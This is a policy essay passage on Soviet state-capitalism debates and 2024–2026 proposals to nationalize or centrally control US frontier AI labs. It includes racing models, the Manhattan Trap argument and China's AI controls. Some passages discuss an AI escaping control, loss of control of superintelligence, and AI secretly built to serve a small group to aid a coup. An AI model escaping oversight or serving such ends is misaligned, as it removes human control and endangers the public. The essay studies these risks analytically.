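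The Trotskyist Paul Morris, who belonged to a rival group, reached a very different conclusion in *The crisis of Stalinism and the theory of state capitalism*. He recalled Trotsky's prediction that either the workers would overthrow the bureaucracy or the bureaucracy would restore capitalism, as it was now doing. If the bureaucracy had been a capitalist ruling class, Morris asked in effect, why had it destroyed itself? He admitted that Trotsky had expected the end to come during the Second World War. Morris's group also denied that the collapse discredited planning. In the Fifth International's *The death agony of Stalinism*, the group blamed the collapse on the lack of workers' democracy and the attempt to build socialism in one country.

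Morris also argued that Harman had quietly replaced Cliff's theory with a different one. Harman thought production had outgrown national borders since the 1970s, so closed economies fell behind what he called multinational capitalism. When they opened up, they ran into debt and couldn't sell their goods. But Cliff had called state capitalism the highest stage capitalism could reach, and Morris noted that members of Cliff's party were still teaching as late as 1986 that the whole world was moving toward it. Harman also blamed falling returns on investment, as Marx had for capitalism in general. That explanation depends on a law of value operating within the Soviet Union, and Cliff had said there was none.

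Morris is right that the theory had changed. Harman's version gives more weight to foreign goods and technology than to foreign armies, which brings it closer to Trotsky's warning about cheap imports than to Cliff's account of military competition. This may well be an improvement, since the Soviet Union was falling behind in computers and consumer goods long before it fell behind in tanks. But because the theory changed, the collapse can't confirm the 1948 version.

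Morris's point about suicide is weaker. In the 1990s many Soviet factory directors and officials became owners of the enterprises they had run, as Trotsky had predicted. But Harman could answer that the same people stayed in charge and only changed the form of their property. Both theories are consistent with this, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

Trotsky, Cliff and Ticktin all said that the Soviet system couldn't last, but none of them predicted when it would end. Cliff's more specific forecasts were less accurate. He expected growth to stall when the Soviet Union had as much machinery as the advanced countries, but it stalled when the economy was little more than half the size of the American one. He also expected spare capacity to go into weapons. American agencies estimated that the defense burden rose from 12–14 percent of output in the early 1970s to 15–17 percent a decade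 later, but this was mainly because the rest of the economy was growing even more slowly than the military budget. Gorbachev then cut the army when American forces were near their Cold War peak in quality and funding. On Cliff's theory, a rival that strong should have made cuts very difficult.

Russia after 1991 is a test of the opposite change, from state to private ownership. The government privatized most of industry in the 1990s, and military spending fell steeply. The economy had also shrunk drastically and Russia's leaders no longer expected a war with the West, so private ownership may not have caused the fall. From the 2000s Russia rearmed while most of its economy was privately owned, and it invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again, on a far larger scale, in 2022.

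## 2024–2026: Proposals to put AI development under state control

After 1991, Russia moved most of its industry from state to private ownership. Since 2024, some American politicians and writers have proposed the reverse for their country's leading AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, all privately owned, build the most capable American models, known as frontier models. Each model is produced by a training run, a computation that can use many thousands of specialized chips for months.

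These companies feel pressure from the investors who pay for the chips, from rival labs, and from customers who can switch to a better model. The founders of OpenAI and then Anthropic feared what companies like Google and Meta would do with AI, and said their own labs would serve humanity's interest. According to Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the same market incentives then turned both labs into big corporations that guard their investors' returns. (The co-author is the data scientist Nathan Sanders, not Senator Bernie Sanders.)

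### The 2024 calls for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known early case for state control of AI development in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 US officials would be asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can, and that they would decide it did. He thought start-ups could not keep their secrets from Chinese spies, and he wanted the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China. He imagined a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and the government rather than outright nationalization, with the labs in a role something like that of the arms maker Lockheed Martin.

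That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating. The plan involved less state ownership than the original Manhattan Project, in which the government owned the bomb plants. The commission mostly proposed paying private companies to speed up their work.

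In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but he thought this was unlikely to happen, according to *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, a Slashdot post by destinyland.

### What the state would take

Nationalization transfers ownership of firms to the state. Under central control, the state decides what firms develop and when, but need not own them. Most current proposals would give the state less control than either.

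Full state ownership would remove private investors. Schneier and Sanders recommend it for labs that can no longer raise enough money on the market. Under their proposal, the labs would become public agencies funded by Congress instead of venture capital, and researchers' pay would be aligned with the civil service. Rivalry between labs could continue, because a government that owned several could make them compete, as the United States did with its weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore.

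In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the public take a 50 percent stake in these companies. The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* explains that the companies would pay a tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and give them to a public fund, so an investor's 10 percent stake would fall to 5 percent. According to Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, seven commissioners would run the fund and spend 5 percent of its value each year on direct payments and other measures to raise living standards.

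The stake would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and would pay out $350 billion a year, or roughly $1,000 per American. This would spread the wealth widely, but also give the public an investor's interest in growth. If the commissioners slowed the companies and the shares lost 40 percent of their value, the payout would fall to $210 billion. The commissioners could accept that loss because they would have to promote public safety as well as financial solvency, but voters would notice the smaller payments.

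Partnerships would change even less. According to Saunders's *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*, President Trump said in June 2026 that he was exploring federal stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which he called a "partnership with the American people". Altman has suggested giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. The model is the 10 percent stake the government took in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. The Reuters columnist Mike Dolan calculated the following June that its value had grown from $10 billion to $50 billion. A government has a reason to protect an investment like that. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* warns that a state that owns part of an AI company may be less willing to investigate it or enforce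 competition law against it. Of the proposed arrangements, this is the closest to Bukharin's state-capitalist trust, in which the state and the financial groups are partners.

A state monopoly on the largest training runs would go much further. Companies could still build and sell smaller models, but only the government could make the most powerful ones, just as only the US government could own atomic bombs under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Merging the leading developers into a single national project under state direction would probably amount to such a monopoly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a version in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then controls its development worldwide.

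A state can control AI development while the labs remain entirely privately owned. If the government in the shoe example forbids both firms to buy the new machines, each goes on earning 12 pence per worker, and neither has to fear what the other will buy. A rule that binds all the American labs could free them from the same fear of one another, but it would not bind labs abroad.

The weakest power is a veto over release. It reduces the incentive to rush an unsafe model to market, but a lab can still race to build the model and use it for its own research.

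| What the state takes | Investors | Rival labs at home | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the shares | Gone; the labs depend on public budgets | Gone only if the labs come under one management | Remain if the labs keep selling |
| Half the shares | Remain, joined by the public | Remain | Remain |
| A partnership or small stake | Remain, joined by the state | Remain | Remain |
| A monopoly of the largest training runs | Gone for those models | Gone for those models | Remain if the state sells access |
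| Command over what labs develop, and when | Remain | Weaker if one rule binds every lab | Remain |
| A veto over release | Remain | Weaker at release, unchanged in research | Remain, but may wait longer |

The state can also become an especially influential customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* calls "chump change" by defense standards. A state that takes over a lab may replace many customers who want cheap software with a single customer that wants military advantage.

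### The 2026 debate over ownership

In May 2026, Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singapore bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, argued for nationalizing parts of the AI industry. In his summary for the DBS podcast *AI and National Interest with Dr. Anthony Annett*, Baig also allows for a smaller step, with the public sector holding a substantial equity stake.

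*Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) sets out the full case for public ownership before disagreeing with it. Supporters fear that rogue actors could use AI to attack power grids or design a pathogen, and that a few companies could turn economic power into political power. They also think the public deserves a share of the returns because it paid for much of the underlying research and produced the data. They present public ownership as a way to make AI safer and to share wealth and power, not as a way to win a race.

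Proposals for state control of AI mainly compare it to nuclear technology, which states control because it can produce both electricity and bombs. Nuclear technology is a good precedent for keeping a dangerous technology out of private hands, but state control of warheads did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building tens of thousands of them.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, attacked all such plans in June. He rejects both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that officials would pick winners, that companies would compete for political favor instead of customers, and that a government with influence over AI models could use that influence to censor people. He also assumes that the United States is in a global race for leadership and thinks private competition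 is the best way to win it. Aschenbrenner also believed the United States was in such a race but drew nearly the opposite conclusion about what to do.

Thierer cites the Trump administration's use of its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. He rightly counts this as political interference, but it also shows that a government can overrule commercial pressure without owning a company. In this case the government was keeping a plant open, and it is much less clear whether officials would use the same power to slow down a profitable AI lab.

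Thierer also quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". Bukharin used similar language in 1915, though he expected capitalists to welcome the fusion. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Sacks called Senator Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax". Trump was also considering public stakes at the time.

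Khanna replied to Baig and Annett in July. He argued that inspectors can guard uranium, but AI consists of code and know-how that has already spread, including through Chinese models that anyone can download. He divided the industry into frontier models, infrastructure such as chips and data centers, and the thousands of firms that build applications. He saw some merit in the case for state ownership only for frontier models, and even there he expected a government to produce AI that was safer but slower to arrive and less capable. He would rather the state act as a referee.

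His point about code is right for models that people can already download, but the next frontier model still needs a very large number of chips in buildings that are hard to hide. The slower progress he predicts is a drawback if the aim is to win a race, but closer to a benefit if the aim is to end one at home. Khanna was writing for Singapore, which builds applications and has never tried to lead in frontier models, so he had less reason than Thierer to worry about falling behind.

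In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column from October 30, Ackerman (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Many readers thought he wanted a bailout, partly because France had paid owners heavily when it nationalized industries in the 1980s. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he explained that the owners should get nothing. He wants to take power away from them, and called the matter "a sovereignty question" between them and the public. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead proposes nationalization as a condition of any bailout.

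### Emergency production powers

Ackerman proposed taking the companies under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and direct scarce materials to defense. It is a weak tool for confiscation because Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The Constitution also requires compensation when the government takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War.

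The act could still give a government considerable control over what a lab does. During a contract dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke it, reportedly to make the company hand over its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Although this was a threat rather than an order, it shows that officials may want control of a lab to get more from it rather than to slow it down.

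*Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) proposed using the act to set up public computing capacity. This would give existing companies another competitor but take nothing from them.

### What has moved in Washington

The Trump administration began by asking companies, in an executive order of June 2, 2026, to let the government assess frontier models for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order gave officials no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

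On September 29 the White House issued another order together with an industry accord. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing.

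Congress has moved more slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

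Three broader proposals existed by early December, but none had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan's revised version) | Independent organizations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards |
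| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organizations | Require approval before any advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block release, and limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to central control. Its evaluators would test models before public release and also before companies used them internally, which an ordinary veto does not cover. The government could also require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". As with the ban on new shoe machines, a lab that kept within such a limit would know that its American rivals had to do the same. But most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

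Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". This is to be expected from companies under competitive compulsion, since a rule lets each be more careful without losing ground to the others. They may also want to write the rule themselves. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act.

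The most sweeping bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and so remove the goal American labs are competing to reach. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on this bill or on two rival Senate bills.

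Hashim and colleagues report that in early December the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stronger standards would protect Americans no matter who finds the next weakness. Control over American labs would not stop foreign researchers from finding it.

### Which proposals assume a foreign rival

The proposals differ greatly in how much attention they pay to other countries.

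| Proposal or argument | Main aim | Place of foreign rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner; the US-China commission | Win a race | China is the reason for the project |
| Thierer, against nationalization | Win a race | Foreign competition is a reason to keep AI private |
| Original FRONTIER Act | Reduce catastrophic risk and keep the American lead | Implied |
| Senator Sanders's fund | Share wealth and power | Absent from the commissioners' goals |
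| Baig and Annett | Improve safety; share wealth and power | The danger comes from rogue actors |
| Ackerman | Take power from the owners | The opponents are at home |
| Schneier and Sanders | Free the labs from investors | The pressure comes from the market |

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act said the bill would ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI". By contrast, the commissioners of Senator Sanders's fund would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

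A plan to share wealth can work without taking a position on China. Rivalry with China is a bigger problem for a plan to make AI safer by relieving commercial pressure, because officials who answer to voters instead of shareholders may still fear falling behind. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large AI companies, points out that the companies already use the race with China to argue for government support without conditions. Publicly owned labs could use the same argument to ask Congress for money.

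Other governments may also want stakes. In *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026), a trade-law blogger asked a supporter of public equity whether the argument applied only to the US government. For Canada, the rival is the United States. Schneier (2026), in *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, argues for a public Canadian system because American companies are subject to American law and increasingly defer to Trump. If many governments reasoned this way, each would own an AI developer partly to avoid depending on the others.

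Barnett and Scher are unusual in comparing rivalry between companies at home with rivalry between states. They list "corporate racing" among the drawbacks of leaving AI to private companies, and "arms race" among those of a US national project. They judge the risk of misuse to be high under private development and low under the project, because fewer people could get hold of the most dangerous models. But they think the project would raise the risk of war from medium to high, and they rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. These ratings are their own judgments.

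## 2024–2026: Would a single national AI project weaken the pressure to race?

Merging the leading American AI developers into a single national project would end their rivalry with one another, but the project would still have a rival in China. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the likely effects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. They concluded that a single project would probably reduce racing among American companies, but that its effect on the race between the United States and China was unclear.

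### What merging the labs would change

A single national project may do less to reduce racing at home than it seems. Hadshar and Davidson point out that teams inside one project can still race each other, and that regulation could reduce racing between separate labs without merging them. Competition also gives labs some reasons to be careful. They look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to seem more responsible, and may win customers with a safer product. A national project would have less reason to do these things.

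The effect of a single national project on the race with China depends mainly on the size of the American lead. A government with a long lead can slow down when its AI becomes dangerous and still stay ahead, so speeding up American development now could reduce racing later. Pooling the labs' chips would probably speed up development, but a merged project would be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas. China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently than the United States, or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

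Some invented numbers show how these effects can cancel out. Suppose American labs will build AGI in 24 months and Chinese labs in 30.

| | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several American labs | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| One American project with pooled chips | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| China pools its chips too | 20 | 26 | 6 |
| Bureaucracy also costs the Americans 3 months | 23 | 26 | 3 |

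In the third row the lead is back to six months, but both countries arrive four months sooner, which leaves less time for safety research.

A rival can quickly erase a lead by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. With a single project, thieves would have fewer security systems to break into, and the project could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to guard than the separate labs did. Hadshar and Davidson think the weights would be harder to steal but that China would try harder to steal them, so they expect centralization to help more against weaker thieves than against China.

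A long lead also improves safety only if the government is willing to use it to slow down. A government that had merged the labs to beat China would find it politically hard to announce a pause just as the project was succeeding. This difficulty may matter more than the other effects, because it could cancel the main benefit of a longer lead.

Hadshar and Davidson say the combined effect is unclear, but their best guess is that the race with China would intensify. They accept they could be wrong, for instance if China had too few chips to respond.

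### A model of the trade between speed and safety

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman at Oxford, models this kind of race mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

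A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety slightly gains *e* × *s* / *µ* for each unit it cuts, because it wins more often. It loses 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, because it would have won that often anyway and now runs more risk when it does. The teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

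*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, five teams each choose a safety level of 1/5, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Two teams each choose 1/2, and the chance falls to 50 percent. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, which happens in one race in five against four equal rivals and in half of races against one.

In this version, the number of teams and their enmity affect the risk only through their product. Going from five teams to two therefore reduces the risk unless enmity rises to at least two and a half times its old level. With five teams and an enmity of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 33 percent. If a merger leaves two teams with an enmity of 1, the chance rises to 50 percent.

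Armstrong and colleagues also calculate how safety depends on what teams know about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1). When every team knows every other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by lowering its own safety level to overtake. The table gives the chance of disaster under each assumption, with *µ* = 1.

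| What teams know | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 72% | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 67% |

In the last row, doubling enmity cancels nearly all the benefit of having fewer teams. The table also shows that the race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader takes more risks when it can see a rival close behind. Secrecy might therefore make a national project safer, although Armstrong and colleagues note that it also makes trust harder to build.

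Fewer teams are not always safer. Suppose skill matters much more than risk-taking (*µ* = 5), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability. The chance of disaster is then 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five, because the winner among five is more likely to be a skilled team that had no need to cut corners.

### What a takeover might do to enmity

If OpenAI beat Anthropic, Anthropic would lose customers and influence, but its staff would presumably prefer that to a catastrophe. Governments may see a foreign victory as at least as bad as a catastrophe, which is an enmity of 1 or more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials could reason as some did in the Cold War, when people used the slogan "Better dead than Red" to say that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear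 war.

A merger can raise average enmity even if nobody becomes more hostile, because it removes the rivals toward which a lab has the least enmity. Suppose each of four American labs has an enmity of 0.2 toward the other three and 1 toward a single Chinese lab, for an average of 0.4. With five teams and *µ* = 1, the first formula gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. After the American labs merge, their project has one rival and an enmity of 1, and the formula again gives 50 percent. This comparison is rough, because the model assumes that every team has the same enmity and the calculation covers only the American side. But it suggests that considering only the number of teams overstates the benefit of merging them.

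A government takeover of AI development could also make the United States and China more hostile to each other. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and China's responses reinforce each other, until a cornered China looks for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait. A government project to win the race would probably intensify this cycle.

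On the other hand, governments can negotiate with each other in ways that companies can't. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams into joint projects to reduce enmity, but a merger of American labs would not bring together the US and China, the rivals for whom that would matter most.

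### The case for a lead that someone can spend

The best argument for central control is that competing American labs can't use their country's full lead over China to work on safety. Suppose the top American lab is eight months ahead of the best Chinese lab but only one month ahead of the next American one. If it stops for two months to make its model safer, it falls behind its American rival. A single national project could stop for six months and still be ahead. Aschenbrenner meant this when he wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right.

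The race model supports him up to a point. When *µ* = 1, the best of five teams is on average one-sixth ahead of the second, and the better of two is one-third ahead. If every team knows every other's capability and enmity stays the same, the leader of two teams can therefore be twice as careful as the leader of five.

Fewer projects also mean fewer chances for an AI to escape control. If each project has a 10 percent chance of building an AI that escapes, and one such AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 41 percent with five independent projects and 19 percent with two. But each additional project also makes it more likely that someone finds a reliable safety method that the others can copy.

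A binding limit on how fast capabilities may grow would give separate labs much of the same freedom to slow down as a merger would, so the case for a merger is strongest for people who doubt that the government could write and enforce such a limit. That case also depends on a lasting lead over rival states. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Test scores don't show how many months one country is ahead, and they tend to converge as a test gets easier for everyone, but the shrinking gap still suggests that a government could not safely count on keeping its lead.

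*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks what the winner would do with a one-year lead. The winner could sabotage China's program, threaten air strikes, share the technology, or enjoy faster growth until China caught up. Advocates of racing rarely say which they have in mind. Rendall and colleagues similarly criticize Aschenbrenner, who seemed to assume that China would not start a war to prevent an American victory and would then accept a safety regime on American terms. They add that the Trump administration had shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would share human goals, so it might not use a lead to work on safety.

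The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent because it was a national project that did not stop even when it had a commanding lead. The United States began it largely for fear of a German bomb, but continued after it became clear that Germany had no serious rival project. By then, many people had other reasons to continue, including the war with Japan.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a national race to superintelligence defeats itself. They accept its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They then ask what China would do if it saw an American project getting close to superintelligence.

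The American lead would disappear if China could steal the project's results. If security prevented theft, China would face an opponent that might soon be able to disable its nuclear weapons. It would then have a strong reason to attack the data centers first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Better security against theft therefore makes an attack more likely. Chinese officials were unlikely to be reassured by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had written that democracies might use AI to reach an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the year the Soviet Union dissolved.

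Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid the danger of war, and they object to each. If China did not understand what was at stake, the United States would have no one to race. Secrecy would fail because the project's data centers would be too big to hide. If China thought it could win, the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to give it time for safety work.

They don't estimate how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence, but argue that the first assumption raises the odds. A country can gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improves very quickly, since otherwise its rivals would keep up. Such quick improvement would also leave researchers the least time to adapt their safety methods. Losing control would also be most dangerous with an AI that could defeat any army.

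They describe the choice facing the two countries as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back too. The numbers below are theirs, arranged to match their description.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. The United States' expected payoff is 10*p* if it holds back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it races. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. So an agreement could work even if each side was far from sure that the other was complying.

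This result depends on assigning a lone winner a payoff of only 2. If American officials valued winning alone at 12, racing would be better for them whatever China did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman have good reasons for the low number, since the winner might face a war, an uncontrollable AI or the end of its democracy. But the result holds only if officials accept those reasons, which most people who want a race do not.

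Even officials who believe them may race. In another of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, but that if it abstains, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it. It considers that as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could nevertheless lead countries to a moratorium.

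The assumption of a decisive advantage may also be wrong. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. They also find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over work that looked harmless, though they note the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. If the advantage is smaller, states have less reason to attack and less reason to race for superintelligence in particular.

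A milder race would remain, because a country can fear falling behind even when it doesn't fear total defeat. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, since armies and civilians use much the same systems. So a national project could keep to a treaty on superintelligence and still face pressure to match China in cyberweapons, drones and commercial AI.

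Their argument concerns projects that try to win the race. A government might instead take over its labs to make them more careful. But this would also create a security dilemma, because both kinds of project put the country's best chips and researchers under government command, and Beijing would have trouble telling which kind it faced.

### Power at home

Hadshar and Davidson think centralization is probably bad on balance, mainly because of its effects inside the United States. A single project would have more resources than any one lab has now and would work more closely with the government. Fewer outside experts could notice wrongdoing, such as AI systems secretly built to serve a small group. With no American competitor, the project would also have less reason to sell its best models. Its leaders might then be the only people in the country with access to the most powerful AI, which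 would make a coup easier.

Katzke and Futerman have the same worry. They argue that a project with an advantage over every foreign army would also have an advantage over everyone else in its own country, and that a race makes this worse because the project would have to work quickly and in secret.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or barring the project from lobbying. But a company in a competitive market has to sell its products to survive, whereas a monopoly would share its models only because a rule required it, and the government could later drop the rule. Competitive compulsion is useful here, and it would be a loss if centralization removed the pressure on labs to share their technology but left the pressure to race China.

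### China's control of its AI firms

The Chinese government already has much of the power over AI companies that some Americans want their own government to have. Most of China's leading AI developers are private, but the party-state can give them orders that the US government could not easily give to Google.

In July 2026, Chinese officials led by the Ministry of Commerce discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models, according to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026). They also considered making the theft or leaking of AI technology a national security offense and restricting who could fund AI start-ups, but had not decided on any of these measures. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai attended the discussions,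 and that concern about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had strengthened the government's wish to protect its own.

In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the rules would cover running restricted models in other countries but not using them online from abroad. Within days, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration to release their models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

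These measures concern who may have Chinese technology, not how fast companies develop it. The government has not merged China's labs, which still compete with one another. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the arrangement "managed pluralism". VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, writes that officials want AI used throughout the economy, in forms they can monitor and steer.

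So the Chinese government's strong powers have not ended competition among the country's firms or produced a single national project. But rivalry with the United States seems to influence how the government uses those powers, since it is guarding its technology much as Washington guards advanced chips.

### Is China racing toward general AI?

American fears of a race go back to 2017, when China announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its later plans are less dramatic. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The initiative is mostly about getting industries to use AI. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to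 the steam engine and electricity, technologies that a country benefits from by using them widely rather than inventing them first.

Chinese officials do see AI as a contest, though. Yin Hejun, the science minister, has called it a new focus of competition among the great powers. A government can want to win that contest without trying to build a superintelligence first.

Spending figures offer weak support for the same conclusion. Transformer notes that Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. This compares one start-up's fundraising with one investor's stake in another company, and it leaves out Alibaba and ByteDance, which are far richer than Zhipu. Better evidence is that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state effort would require.

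China may also be spending less because the United States has restricted its access to advanced chips since 2022. A company that can't buy enough chips has good reason to emphasize efficiency and practical uses. If the chip shortage is the main reason, looser controls or better Chinese chips could lead to a race that readers wouldn't expect from the documents.

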